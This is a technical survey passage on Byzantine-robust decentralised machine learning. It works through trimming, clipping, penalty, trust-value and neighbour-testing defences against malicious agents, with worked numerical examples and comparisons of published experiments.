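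This range is narrow if the agents have similar data and wide if they don't, and the agents may not settle on one point within it. Sundaram and Gharesifard describe five agents that are all linked to one another. Three honest agents have losses that are smallest at 0, a fourth honest agent has a loss that is smallest at 9, and the fifth agent is malicious. While the attacker copies the three, the fourth agent's value is the highest they see, so they discard it and the honest agents all drift towards 0. Once they are close to 0, the attacker switches to a value above the fourth agent's. The three then discard the attacker's value and use the fourth agent's, so the honest agents move towards a compromise between 0 and 9. The attacker then goes back to copying the three. By repeating this cycle, it keeps the honest agents moving back and forth forever, even though they agree with one another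 throughout.

No method can guarantee finding the value that minimises the honest agents' total loss if their losses may differ freely, even with a single possible attacker and every link in place. In the previous section, an attacker claimed an observation of 30 while the nine honest observations averaged 0. Suppose instead that the tenth agent is honest and really observed 30. The best value for the honest agents is then 3 instead of 0. The messages are the same in both cases, so any method must give the same answer, which is off by at least 1.5 in one of them. Trimming gives 0.19, which is close to the best value if the tenth agent is lying but 2.81 too low if it is honest.

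The error can be much larger when links are sparse. Sundaram and Gharesifard construct a network that, for 40 agents, has a fully linked core of 30. Each of the other ten is linked to three core agents, and no core agent is linked to more than one of the ten. With F = 1, a method must therefore allow for all ten being malicious. Suppose everyone is honest, the core agents' losses are smallest at 0 and the outer agents' at 8. The best shared value is 2, but any method that guarantees to stay within the honest agents' range must return 0, which ignores the losses of a quarter of the agents. This happens even though the network is 3-robust and so meets the condition for consensus.

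This is a serious drawback for agents with unusual data. In the two-group digit test by He and colleagues, the agents at the only link between the groups could easily discard each other's messages as outliers.

### Models with many parameters

Sundaram and Gharesifard's results are for a single parameter. With a million parameters, there is no obvious highest or lowest model, so Yang and Bajwa (2019), in *BRIDGE*, trim each parameter separately. An agent with n neighbours, up to b of which may be Byzantine, drops the b highest and b lowest received values of each parameter. It averages the remaining n − 2b values with its own and then subtracts its gradient step. Unlike in W-MSR, the agent drops b values at each end even if they are not more extreme than its own.

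Agent A from the first section held 2.0 and received 4.0, 3.0 and 6.0. With b = 1, it drops the 3.0 and the 6.0, averages 2.0 and 4.0 to get 3.0, and arrives at 2.9 after its gradient step. If it averaged all four values with equal weights, it would arrive at 3.65. If D sends 600 instead of 6.0, A still arrives at 2.9. In both cases, however, A learns from only one of its three neighbours.

An agent may drop different neighbours for different parameters, so the result may not be a weighted average of the neighbours' models. For example, if three agents have the models (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), dropping the highest and lowest value of each parameter leaves (0, 0, 0). This is not a weighted average of the three models, because the parameters of any such average add up to 1. The slides *Adversarial-resilient Machine Learning for the Internet-of-Things* (2021) present this as the main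 difficulty in analysing the method, since proofs for plain averaging depend on each update being a weighted average of the neighbours' models.

Yang and Bajwa nevertheless prove that the honest agents reach consensus and that, as each agent's sample grows, their common model approaches the best one for the underlying distribution. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because they assume that all agents draw their data from the same distribution. With unlimited data, each honest agent could therefore find the same best model alone. Collaborating helps because agents actually have finite samples. The proof also requires strongly convex losses, which neural networks do not have, and a condition on the network that nobody knows how to check efficiently. Yang and Bajwa observed that random networks often meet this condition once every agent has more than 2b neighbours.

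Other filters can take the place of the trimmed mean. Yang and colleagues describe variants of BRIDGE that borrow rules from systems with a server:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter, so the agents do not have to decide how many values to drop.
- Krum scores each model by its squared distances to the models nearest to it, ignoring the farthest, and keeps only the model with the lowest score. In the ten-agent example it would pick 0.
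- Bulyan first selects a set of models with a rule such as Krum and then filters them parameter by parameter.

Krum keeps one whole model, so it avoids mixing parameters from different neighbours but loses the averaging that makes collaboration worthwhile. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) notes that when Bulyan uses Krum, its computing time grows with the square of the number of models.

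### Tests with more attackers

*Resilient Peer-to-peer Learning based on Adaptive Aggregation* (Bhowmick and Koutsoukos, 2025) tested three BRIDGE variants, including trimming and Krum, on neural networks trained by agents with different kinds of data. These conditions are harder than those the 2019 theory covers.

| Task | Agents | Malicious | How the data differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising physical activities | 30 | 13 | One person's recordings per agent |
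| Classifying handwritten digits | 10 | 3 | Two digits per agent |
| Detecting spam | 10 | 3 | Uneven split |

Krum needs at least 2F + 3 agents to tolerate F attackers, and the experiments used the most attackers this allows. The attackers flipped the signs of their parameters, sent random distortions, manipulated the inner product or used the hidden shift called "a little is enough". Bhowmick and Koutsoukos measured the test accuracy of the worst-performing honest agent.

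Under the hidden shift, every BRIDGE variant failed to learn the activity task. Trimming offers little protection against this attack because the false values stay within the normal spread of the honest ones. On the digits, one BRIDGE variant came close to the best method tested. The results therefore depend heavily on the task and the attack, and three small tasks are not enough to show which filter is best.

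Bhowmick and Koutsoukos's own method did best in all the tests. An agent runs each neighbour's model on its own data, ignores the models that do worse than its own, and gives more weight to the remaining models with a smaller loss. They prove a guarantee for any number of malicious neighbours, so in theory the method has no breakdown point. It requires every agent to start close to a good solution, and the tests used at most 13 attackers out of 30.

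The guarantee is also limited because it bounds an agent's loss on its own data, and an agent that trained alone would meet the same bound under the same assumptions. It shows that malicious neighbours do no lasting harm by this measure, but not that honest neighbours help.

Lee and Panagou get an exact result by assuming a weaker attacker. Every agent is honest, but an attacker can alter or block messages on up to F links in each round. The agents use Q-learning, a method for learning by trial and error how good each action is. Each agent forwards its neighbours' values as well as its own, and accepts a value only if it receives at least 3F + 1 matching copies. This keeps the exchange symmetric, so the filter does not introduce a bias, and all agents converge to the exact solution.

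The network must have enough separate two-step routes between agents, and a computer can check this condition, unlike r-robustness, in polynomial time. However, the number of values an agent forwards can grow with the square of its number of neighbours. The method does not let a network tolerate more malicious agents, because an agent that lies about its own value sends the same lie along every route.

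## Capping the pull of each message

Trimming protects agents by dropping messages, including some from honest agents. An agent can instead keep every message and limit how far each one can move its model. An attacker then gains nothing by exaggerating beyond that limit, and an honest neighbour with unusual data keeps some influence.

### ClippedGossip

In ClippedGossip, which He and colleagues introduced in 2022, each agent subtracts its own parameters from those of each neighbour. If the difference is longer than a clipping radius τ, the agent shortens it to length τ without changing its direction. It then averages as usual:

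xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ clip(xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k), τ), with clip(z, τ) = z · min(1, τ/‖z‖).

‖z‖ is the length of z. When the model has many parameters, the agent shortens the whole difference at once. This avoids mixing parts of different neighbours' models, which happens when the agent trims each parameter separately.

Suppose that in the ten-agent example every agent gives a weight of 0.1 to each of the ten values, including its own, and uses a radius of 1. The agent at 0 shortens the differences of 1.5 and −1.5 to 1 and −1, so the eight honest differences still add up to 0. It also shortens the attacker's difference of 3 to 1, so it moves by 0.1, and it would move by the same amount if the attacker reported 300. Plain averaging with the same weights would move it by 0.3 if the attacker reported 3 and by 30 if the attacker reported 300.

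A fixed radius slows the attacker but doesn't stop it. Any two honest agents pull each other equally hard in opposite directions, so their pulls cancel in the honest mean. The attacker's pull isn't cancelled, and it adds 0.1 to that mean every round as long as the attacker stays at least 1 away from every honest agent. The honest agents therefore come to agree and drift together towards the attacker's value of 3, getting within 1 of it after about 20 rounds. If the attacker reports 300 instead, they drift at the same speed for almost 3,000 rounds.

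The radius therefore has to shrink as the honest agents approach one another. Once they all hold the same value, any message with a different value comes from an attacker, so the right radius is 0.

### Choosing the radius

A large radius lets attackers pull harder, and a small one distorts honest messages. He and colleagues bound the error from each source and choose the radius that minimises the sum of the two bounds:

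τᵢ² = (1/δᵢ) × Σ Wᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over agent i's honest neighbours j.

δᵢ is the total weight of agent i's malicious neighbours. For the agent at 0, the squared honest differences add up to 9, so the weighted sum is 0.9. Dividing by 0.1 gives 9, and the radius is 3. The agent moves by 0.3 whether the attacker reports 3 or 300.

No agent can compute this radius, because the sum includes only honest neighbours and no agent knows which of its neighbours are honest. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, object that requiring this knowledge contradicts the basic assumption of the problem.

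He and colleagues use a different rule in practice. Each agent sorts its neighbours by distance, leaves out the farthest ones up to the largest malicious weight it expects, and takes the square root of the weighted sum of the remaining squared distances. If the agent at 0 counts itself among the ten, it leaves out only the attacker and gets a radius of about 0.95. He and colleagues describe the practical radius as a bit smaller than the theoretical one, but here it is less than a third as large because the practical formula doesn't divide by δᵢ. The smaller radius does no harm in this example. If all nine honest agents use the practical rule, their radii shrink as they converge, and the agents settle near 0.2 whether the attacker reports 3 or 300, close to the 0.19 they reached with trimming.

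It is unclear how much the choice of radius matters in general. In 2022, He and colleagues tried fixed radii from 0.1 to 10 on a network of ten honest agents and two attackers, and accuracy changed little. In 2024, Gaucher and colleagues nevertheless called the radius a very sensitive parameter and noted that no theory supports the practical rule. They proposed two rules that agents can compute. One sets a separate radius for each agent, and the other sets a single radius for the whole network, which requires some coordination. The guarantees cover averaging but not training, and only the version with separate radii always converges.

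An attacker can also try to increase its weight by claiming to have few neighbours, because the Metropolis rule gives such agents more weight on their links. He et al. point out that this gains the attacker little, since the weight can't exceed 1 divided by the honest agent's own degree. In the example from the first section, agent A has degree 4 and gives D a weight of 0.2. D can raise this to at most 0.25 by lying about its degree.

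### Honest information at a bottleneck

The main evidence for shortening messages instead of dropping them comes from a test with no attacker. In 2022, He and colleagues trained 20 agents in the two-group network described earlier, which they call a dumbbell. Each group had ten fully linked agents and images of only five of the ten digits.

They compared plain averaging and ClippedGossip with the trimmed mean, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the received models) and a method by Guo and colleagues that tests neighbours' models on local data. After 900 rounds, they averaged the models in the first group and tested the result on all ten digits. The trimmed mean, the geometric median and Guo's method reached only about 50% accuracy, the score of a model that classifies five digits perfectly and always gets the other five wrong. ClippedGossip did about as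 well as plain averaging. When both groups held all ten digits, every rule did well, since each group could learn the whole task without the other.

Trimming removes the one model that arrives over the link in every round, so no information about the other five digits gets through. Clipping only shortens that model's pull, so its small pulls add up over many rounds. An attacker's pulls add up in the same way.

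He and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to add a second link between the groups, placed at random, which made plain averaging and ClippedGossip faster but left the other rules at 50%. The other, bucketing, has each agent randomly pair the received models and average each pair before applying its rule, so that the unusual model stands out less. This raised the trimmed mean above 50%, though not to ClippedGossip's level, and barely changed the other two. With both remedies, every rule exceeded 50%.

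Similar data did not always solve the problem either. When both groups had the same kind of data from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the trimmed mean and the geometric median gave each group a model with more than 80% accuracy. But when He and colleagues averaged the models of all the agents, accuracy fell below 30%, because the two groups had learned incompatible solutions. ClippedGossip kept the groups' models close enough for the overall average to work.

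ClippedGossip also did best with attackers present, on two better-connected networks of 11 and 12 agents with two attackers each. In another test, five honest agents were connected in a ring, and one of them had three malicious neighbours and two honest ones. Training with the trimmed mean or the geometric median failed, while ClippedGossip with a radius of 0.1 worked. However, all five agents had the same kind of data, so an agent that hardly used its neighbours' messages would probably have done well too. These tests ran once per setting. Later attacks, described below, did more damage to ClippedGossip.

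### Letting agents disagree at a price

Clipping limits the pull within the averaging step. Peng, Li and Ling (2021) instead build the limit into the problem that the agents solve. They drop the requirement that all agents hold the same parameters and charge for disagreement:

minimise f₁(x₁) + … + f_N(x_N) + p × Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|, summed over all links.

p is the price per unit of disagreement. The extra term is called a total-variation penalty. With p = 0, every agent trains alone. As p rises, the agents move closer together, and above some value they agree exactly.

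The absolute-value penalty caps each message's pull because its slope is the same at every distance. In each round, an agent takes a gradient step on its own loss, and each neighbour pulls it with strength p towards the value that neighbour reports, however far away that value is. With a squared penalty, the pull would grow with distance, so a report of 300 would pull an agent at 0 a hundred times as hard as a report of 3.

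Suppose all ten agents are linked, and the nine honest ones have the losses ½(x − θ)² used earlier, where θ is an agent's own observation. The pulls between honest agents cancel when averaged, while the attacker pulls every honest agent upwards with strength p. The mean of the honest agents therefore settles at p, as long as they all stay below the attacker's value.

| Price p | Where the honest agents settle | Honest mean |
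|---|---|---|
| 0 | At their own observations, −1.5 to 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Between −0.6 and 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | All at 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | All at 1 | 1 |

The result is the same whether the attacker reports 3 or 300. The attacker's effect is proportional to the coupling, the strength with which agents depend on their neighbours. These nine agents need a coupling of at least 0.2 to agree exactly, and anything above that only strengthens the attacker. If they accept some disagreement, they can lower the coupling below 0.2, which also reduces the attacker's effect.

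The right cap depends on the data, which nobody knows in advance. The pulls of several attackers also add up, so four attackers, each linked to everyone, pull the mean four times as far as one. The cap limits honest neighbours too. If the tenth agent is honest and observed 30, a cap of 0.2 leaves it at 28.2 and the other nine at 0.2, although the best shared value is 3. The tenth agent at least keeps a model that fits its own data.

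He and colleagues acknowledge that Peng and Ling's earlier version of the method works when agents have different data, provided the losses are strongly convex. But they note that its convergence guarantee is worse than the guarantee for a single agent training alone, so the theory does not show that collaboration helps.

### How many attackers clipping can withstand

He and colleagues state their guarantee for ClippedGossip in terms of two numbers. The first, δmax, is the largest total weight that malicious neighbours have with any honest agent. The second, the spectral gap γ, measures how fast the honest agents would agree on their own. To compute γ, they remove the attackers and add the weight each honest agent gave them to the weight it gives its own value. γ is then 1 − β, where β is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the resulting table of weights. It is 1 if the honest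 agents fully agree after one round and 0 if they are split into disconnected groups.

With the theoretical radius, one round multiplies the mean squared distance from the honest mean by at most

(1 − γ + c√δmax)².

The −γ term comes from averaging, and the c√δmax term comes from attackers and clipping errors. The agents are guaranteed to get closer only if γ is larger than c√δmax. In the proof, c² is 32, so this requires δmax < γ²/32.

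This is very strict. In a fully linked network with equal weights, it allows only about 3% of the agents to be malicious, so it doesn't cover the ten-agent example. In the dumbbell network, γ is about 0.015, and an attacker's weight would have to be below 0.00001. He and colleagues say their method is provably robust with a malicious share of 10% and γ = 0.35, but the constant in their proof would put the limit in that case at about 0.4%.

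The later analysis by Gaucher and colleagues (2025) gives much better limits and shows how far any method could improve on them. They call a method r-robust on a given network if, whatever the starting values, using it once multiplies the mean squared distance from the original honest mean by a factor r below 1. This property is unrelated to the r-robust networks of LeBlanc and colleagues in the previous section.

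The test is less strict than requiring agents to stay within the range of the honest values. Repeated exchanges can meet that requirement only if there are at least (d + 2)f + 1 agents, where d is the number of model parameters and f is the number of attackers. With a million parameters and one attacker, that is more than a million agents. The limits of Gaucher and colleagues do not depend on the number of parameters.

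Their limits use b, the largest total weight of malicious neighbours around any honest agent, and μ₂, the algebraic connectivity of the network that remains when the attackers are removed. If every link has weight 1, b is simply a number of neighbours. Each agent applies a robust rule F to its differences from its neighbours, zⱼ = xᵢ − xⱼ, and subtracts the result, multiplied by a communication step size, from its own value. F should come close to the weighted sum of the honest differences:

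‖F − Σ wⱼzⱼ‖² ≤ ρb × Σ wⱼ‖zⱼ‖², with both sums over honest neighbours.

wⱼ is the weight of the link to neighbour j, and ρ measures how good the rule is, with smaller values being better. If all the honest neighbours agree with the agent, the right side is 0 and no error is allowed. A fixed clipping radius fails this condition, since an attacker could still move the agent.

Gaucher and colleagues prove that any rule meeting the condition passes their test if μ₂ is larger than 2ρb. Their own clipping rule, CS₊, has ρ = 2. When links have weight 1, an agent using CS₊ sets the radius to the distance of its 2b-th farthest neighbour. In the ten-agent example, b is 1, and the two farthest neighbours of the agent at 0 are at distances 3 and 1.5. The radius is therefore 1.5, and the agent treats a report of 300 as 1.5.

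| Rule | μ₂ must exceed | Malicious share in a fully linked network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 2b | Below 1/3 |
| CS₊ | 4b | Below 1/5 |
| Trimming by distance | 8b | Below 1/9 |
| ClippedGossip, theoretical radius | 8b | Below 1/9 |

In trimming by distance, an agent drops the neighbours farthest from it, up to a total weight of b. The guarantee for iterative outlier scissors, a rule by Wu, Chen and Ling (2023), weakens as the network grows. With 100 honest agents, all linked to one another, the guarantee covers one attacker, compared with 24 for CS₊.

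These figures look favourable because fully linked networks have a very high μ₂. In any other network with links of weight 1, μ₂ is at most the smallest number of honest neighbours that any honest agent has. For CS₊, every honest agent therefore needs more than 4b honest neighbours, and even that may be too few if the network has a bottleneck. For ten honest agents, μ₂ is about 0.38 in a ring and about 0.17 in the dumbbell. Both are far below 2, the value that even the best possible rule would need against one malicious neighbour.

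### Why no rule can do better in general

The proof that μ₂ must exceed 2b uses three groups of equal size. Each agent is linked to every other agent in its group and to k agents in each of the other two groups. One group is malicious, so every honest agent has k malicious neighbours, but the honest agents don't know which group it is.

Suppose everyone in group 1 holds 0, group 2 reports 0 and group 3 reports 1. If group 3 is malicious, all the honest agents already hold the right value, and a method that passes the test must keep them at 0. Group 1's agents can't rule this out, so they must stay at 0 whenever one of the other groups also reports 0.

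Suppose groups 1 and 2 are honest and hold 0 and 1. The malicious group 3 reports 0 to group 1 and 1 to group 2. Each honest group sees one other group that agrees with it, so neither moves, and the honest agents never get closer to their mean of 0.5. In this network μ₂ is exactly 2k, or 2b. Larger groups give every agent more honest neighbours but do not help, because the links between the groups stay the same.

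The theorem shows that when μ₂ is at or below 2b, no method can guarantee passing the test on all networks with that combination of μ₂ and b. A guarantee based on other properties of a network could still tolerate more attackers in particular cases. Gaucher and colleagues found one rule that reaches 2b, but it requires knowing which agents are honest. They leave open whether any rule that agents can actually compute reaches 2b.

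Passing the test gives a guarantee for only one round. The honest agents converge over many rounds, but each round can shift their mean a little, and these shifts add up. In the ten-agent example, the bound for CS₊ allows the mean to move by as much as 2, beyond the highest honest value of 1.5. The actual shift may be much smaller, because the bound must cover the worst attack on any starting values.

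Attackers can also withhold messages, which would stall a network where every agent waits for all its neighbours. Gaucher and colleagues show that an agent can safely go ahead once the missing messages have a total weight of at most b. Under their simplest bound, this doubles the connectivity CS₊ needs, from 4b to 8b.

### An attack on the slowest pattern

Attackers can also use the theory to choose which pattern of disagreement to increase. The dissensus attack of He and colleagues increases the disagreement that will remain after the next round. Much of this increase doesn't last, because some patterns of disagreement fade within a few rounds. The spectral heterogeneity attack of Gaucher and colleagues increases only the pattern that fades slowest, which corresponds to μ₂.

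In the first section's example, three agents in a line hold 0, 3 and 9. If attackers can reach all three, Dissensus pushes them in the directions −3, −3 and 6. The spectral attack pushes them by −4.5, 0 and 4.5, which drives the two ends apart. In a large network, the slowest pattern usually has positive values on one side of the weakest cut and negative values on the other, so the attack splits the network there.

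The attacker must know the links and current parameters of all the honest agents and be able to send each neighbour a different message. It sends each neighbour a value close to that neighbour's own, shifted in the chosen direction. In the tests, the attackers searched for the shift size that would do the most damage against each defence, because trimming would remove a poorly chosen shift and so look stronger than it is.

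Gaucher and colleagues tested this on 26 honest agents that learned to recognise handwritten digits. The agents formed two groups of 13, and each agent had eight links to the other group, which gives a μ₂ of 16. The number of malicious neighbours per honest agent ranged from 1 to 11. On this network, the theory guarantees CS₊ with up to three malicious neighbours per honest agent and trimming by distance with up to one. The general limit is reached at eight.

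The spectral attack disrupted three defences (ClippedGossip with a practical radius, trimming by distance, and iterative outlier scissors) more than the dissensus and "a little is enough" attacks did. CS₊ held up well. Gaucher and colleagues conclude that the methods ranked as the theory predicted and that some failed before the general limit. However, they designed both the attack and the defence that withstood it best, and each training test used a single random seed. Separate tests of pure averaging used six.

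### The error that differing data leave

If honest agents may have different data, no aggregation rule can eliminate all error, even in a fully linked network with few attackers. In the previous section, an error of at least 1.5 was unavoidable because an observation of 30 was possible.

The same argument works when any share δ of agents send messages consistent with having observed the value a, and everyone else observed 0. The best value is 0 if these agents are malicious and δa if they are honest, so any answer is off by at least δa/2 in one of the two cases.

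Researchers usually measure heterogeneity by ζ², the mean squared distance between the honest agents' gradients and their average. With the squared losses used here, ζ² is δ(1 − δ)a² if everyone is honest. The gradient of the average loss equals the distance from the best value, so in one of the two cases the squared gradient at the answer is at least

δ²a²/4 = δζ²/(4(1 − δ)).

With one such agent in ten and a = 30, ζ² is 81 and the squared gradient is at least 2.25. The error grows with the share of malicious agents a method must allow for and with the heterogeneity of the honest agents. It disappears only if either the share or the heterogeneity is zero.

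He and colleagues prove that ClippedGossip's error in fully linked networks is at most on the order of δζ², which is within a constant factor of this minimum. For sparser networks, their bound is on the order of δmaxζ²/γ², so the guarantee is much worse when the spectral gap γ is small. Gaucher and colleagues reduce the dependence from 1/γ² to 1/γ by having agents average several times between gradient steps, which requires more communication. Both sparse-network results are upper bounds, so the true error may be smaller.

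To test how the error depends on δmax, He and colleagues used a variant of the dumbbell with 11 honest agents and added as many as three attackers that used dissensus. They adjusted the weights to keep γ constant. Accuracy fell as the attackers' weight grew. With three attackers, the average of all the honest models did worse than the average of the models within either group, so the two groups had effectively stopped learning together.

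The minimum error can be avoided if a model is large enough to fit every honest agent's data at once, because all the honest gradients then vanish at the same point and little heterogeneity is left near the solution. He and colleagues note that earlier work on systems with a server avoided the remaining error in this way, under an additional condition on the gradients. This doesn't help when the correct answer to the same question differs between agents, as it does for firms whose machines wear out at different rates.

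## Judging neighbours, and the limits of any test

With trimming or clipping, an agent judges each message without using what it saw in earlier rounds. It may discard the same neighbour's value a hundred times and still have to consider it in the next round, and it also discards or shortens some honest messages. If the agent could identify the corrupted neighbour, it could ignore it permanently and average the rest normally. In the ten-agent example, the honest agents would then end at their true mean of 0 instead of 0.19.

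An agent cannot always tell from messages alone whether a neighbour is honest, because an attacker that follows the algorithm with a false loss function looks exactly like an honest agent. A test of neighbours therefore needs other information, such as a physical signal, an assumption about honest agents' data, or the testing agent's own data.

### Evidence from the radio signal

Agents that communicate by radio can check some of what a sender claims. A signal's power and direction of arrival depend on where the sender is, so the receiver can use them to detect an agent that lies about its position. *Resilient Distributed Optimization for Multi-Agent Cyberphysical Systems* (2022) uses such evidence in the form of trust values between 0 and 1. A value above 0.5 suggests that the sender is honest and a value below 0.5 that it is malicious, but any single value may be wrong.

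If the errors are independent from round to round, they soon have little effect. Suppose each trust value has a 0.6 probability of falling on the correct side of 0.5, and an agent judges a neighbour by the majority of the values it has seen. The agent misjudges the neighbour 40% of the time after one value, about 2% of the time after 101 values, and less than once in 100,000 times after 501 values.

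With such values, every honest agent converges with probability 1 to the model that minimises the honest agents' total loss, according to *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023), a survey of these methods. Later gradient steps undo the harm from false messages that get through early, whereas in pure averaging that harm is permanent. The guarantee holds even if malicious agents account for more than half of the network's connections, because an agent judges each neighbour separately.

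This is compatible with the impossibility result because a trust value is information that the attacker's parameters don't affect. An attacker that claims an observation of 30 and computes every later message correctly is still sending from the wrong place. But the guarantee depends on how accurate the trust values are, and the 2022 paper takes those as given. A check on position would not catch a hacked car that reports its position correctly but sends false parameters, or an honest car with mislabelled images.

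Attackers can also behave well most of the time. Suppose an agent's trust values average 0.6 when it behaves honestly and 0.4 when it attacks. An agent that attacks in one round out of ten has a long-run average of 0.58, which is well above 0.5. To catch it, another agent would have to tell 0.58 from 0.6, which takes roughly a hundred times as many values as telling 0.4 from 0.6. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (2025) addresses attackers of this kind, whose probability of attacking may change over time. It still guarantees detection, provided that honest agents all have the same expected trust value and the expected value for malicious agents never rises above a fixed limit.

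### Comparing neighbours' gradients

Agents without such a signal can look for neighbours whose gradients differ from the rest by more than chance would explain. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, do this once, after a warm-up phase in which the agents train with an existing robust rule until their models are close together. The test then goes as follows:

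1. Each agent splits a reserved part of its data into two random halves, computes a gradient on each half and sends both to its neighbours.
2. The receiving agent forms a robust average, ĝ, of its neighbours' first-half gradients.
3. It scores each neighbour by multiplying the two deviations from that average: S = (g₁ − ĝ) · (g₂ − ĝ).
4. It cuts off the neighbours whose scores exceed a threshold.

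An honest neighbour's two gradients deviate from the average only by chance. The two deviations are independent, so their product is about as likely to be negative as positive. A neighbour with false data deviates in the same direction both times, which gives a large positive score.

The agent also uses this symmetry to set the threshold. The number of scores far below zero estimates how many honest neighbours have scores equally far above it. The agent picks the lowest threshold T at which the number of scores below −T is at most a fifth of the number above T. Suppose six honest neighbours score −2.1, −1.2, −0.4, 0.5, 1.3 and 2.0, and five malicious ones score more than 40. T is then about 1.2, with one score below −T and seven above T. The agent cuts off all five attackers, along with the two honest neighbours at 1.3 and 2.0.

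After that, the agents train without a robust rule, correcting only for links that now run in one direction. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agents converge as fast as a network without attackers, up to a constant factor, and with no remaining error. The proof assumes that all honest agents draw data from the same distribution, that fewer than half of all agents are malicious, and that malicious gradients differ from honest ones by clearly more than the sampling noise.

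In the main tests, 150 agents, 20% of them malicious, learned to classify images. Each pair of agents was linked with probability 0.5. The results below give the accuracy of the honest agents' average model on handwritten digits under two attacks, with each robust rule used either throughout or only for the warm-up. UBAR is the method by Guo and colleagues described below, and BALANCE filters neighbours by their distance.

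| Robust rule | Noisy gradients: rule throughout | Noisy gradients: with identification | Inner-product manipulation: rule throughout | Inner-product manipulation: with identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 93.3% | 97.4% | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Iterative outlier scissors | 76.3% | 96.9% | 10.9% | 97.4% |
| BALANCE | 97.3% | 97.3% | 97.2% | 97.3% |

Identifying malicious neighbours greatly improved the weakest rule but barely helped the strongest. On the digits, the honest agents found all their malicious neighbours under each of three attacks, but between 4% and 40% of the neighbours they cut off were honest. That loss was tolerable in this network because each agent had about 75 neighbours, 15 of them malicious, so even at 40% it lost only about 10 of its 60 honest ones. In a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, cutting off one honest neighbour would remove half of its links.

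Detection became less reliable in simulations where malicious data resembled honest data, and in others where malicious agents made up 30% or more of the network. Missing an attacker is serious because the agents have no other protection after the test. The test runs only once, so an attacker that sends honest gradients during it could stay in the network and attack afterwards. The experiments did not include such an attacker.

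### Raising an alarm without naming the culprit

Bakshi, Ghasvarianjahromi and colleagues (2024) observe in *VALID* that attacks are rare, while robust rules reduce accuracy in every run. Their agents therefore train with an ordinary decentralised method and check the result at the end. If there are no attackers, the agents reach the exact solution. If there are, each honest agent either ends with a model consistent with the limits on honest data or raises an alarm.

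During training, agents send their neighbours their models and gradients. Afterwards they check that every agent sent the same values to all its neighbours, and that each new model follows from the earlier messages by the update rule. They compare hashes (short fingerprints of the data) to avoid sending the whole record again, and reveal the hash keys only after everyone has committed to an answer. Then they check that the final gradients add up to about zero and that their mean squared size is below a limit they agreed on in advance.

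That limit restricts what a careful liar can do. If the tenth agent in the example claims an observation of a and otherwise follows the algorithm, the agents end at a/10, where the mean squared gradient is 0.9 + 0.09a². A claim of 30 gives 81.9, so agents who know that honest data never give more than 2 raise the alarm. The largest claim that passes is about 3.5, which moves the result to 0.35. Bakshi and colleagues prove that an attacker can always do this much damage against any method of this kind that finds the exact solution when nobody attacks. The agents have to know how much honest data can differ to use the method.

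Bakshi and colleagues tested VALID on 20 agents in two groups joined by two links, with some of the digit images rotated so that the agents' data differed. Without an attacker, VALID learned better than UBAR and the median version of BRIDGE. When one agent added random noise to its parameters, VALID's accuracy fell as the noise grew, while that of the other two hardly changed. VALID did detect the attack, but random noise is much easier to detect than a consistent lie. The researchers had also set VALID's sensitivity by experiment, as high as possible without a false alarm, in a network they knew to be free of attackers, and real users would not have that knowledge.

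When the alarm goes off, the agents know that someone is attacking but not who. They must then switch to a robust rule or stop training and look for the attacker. An attacker who only wants to stop VALID from producing a model can therefore set off the alarm in every run.

### Testing a neighbour's model on one's own data

Guo and colleagues' UBAR relies on each agent's own data, which the attacker can't touch. In each round, an agent shortlists the neighbours whose parameters are closest to its own. It then runs each shortlisted model on a random sample of its own training data and averages the models whose loss is no higher than its own model's. If none qualifies, it takes the shortlisted model with the lowest loss. Finally, it mixes the result with its own parameters and takes a gradient step.

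The shortlist saves computing time, and the loss test catches altered models that stay close to honest ones. The agent must know what share of its neighbours is honest, since this sets the length of the shortlist. If it doesn't know, Guo and colleagues suggest assuming a single honest neighbour. They assume all agents draw data from the same distribution.

In 2020 tests of UBAR, 30 honest agents classified digits and small photographs while malicious agents made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the network. In every case, the worst-performing honest agent using UBAR did about as well as under plain averaging without attackers. Krum, Bulyan, the median and BRIDGE all failed under a hidden-shift attack with 50% malicious agents. UBAR took 0.55 seconds per round to combine the models, compared with 0.05 for plain averaging and 16.22 for Bulyan.

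UBAR did less well in later tests. It was among the rules that failed He and colleagues' two-group digit test in 2022, and in 2024 Bakshi and colleagues found that it lost accuracy on the rotated images even without an attacker. In the 2026 comparison above, it was about four points below the best result, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to its need for an exact count of malicious neighbours.

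The ten-agent example shows why differing data are a problem. With the squared losses used earlier, an honest agent that starts at its own observation has a loss of zero, so every neighbour with a different value looks worse. This includes the eight honest neighbours, whose values the agent needs to find the mean. The test therefore rejects their useful information along with the attack.

### The argument that robustness conflicts with learning

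Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, argue that this is a general problem. They divide robust rules into those that measure an update's distance from a reference point, such as Krum and clipping, and those that measure a model's performance, such as UBAR's loss test. They claim that, with either kind of rule, an agent able to judge perfectly would have nothing left to learn.

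They state the claim through two games. In the judging game, a challenger prepares one harmless and one harmful update and shows the agent one of them. The agent must decide which one it received, using its own data and possibly some further information. In the learning game, the agent must use only its own data to produce a model almost as good as one trained on the whole distribution. An agent's learning potential is how much better it would do at the learning game with everyone's data than with its own.

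For distance rules, the theorem implies that an agent which always wins the judging game also wins the learning game alone. To win every time, the agent needs a reference point and a threshold such that an update is harmless exactly when it lies within the threshold. It could then search near the reference point for an update that passes its own test, and so build a good model without its neighbours. The search might take impractically long, but the agent would already have the knowledge it needs.

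An agent with something to learn needs a threshold that lets in unfamiliar values. The honest agent at −1.5 must accept values 1.5 away from its own to reach the honest mean of 0. An attacker can then send −3, which is equally far away in the other direction. The attacker can also stay within the threshold in every round and let the shifts in the agent's value add up.

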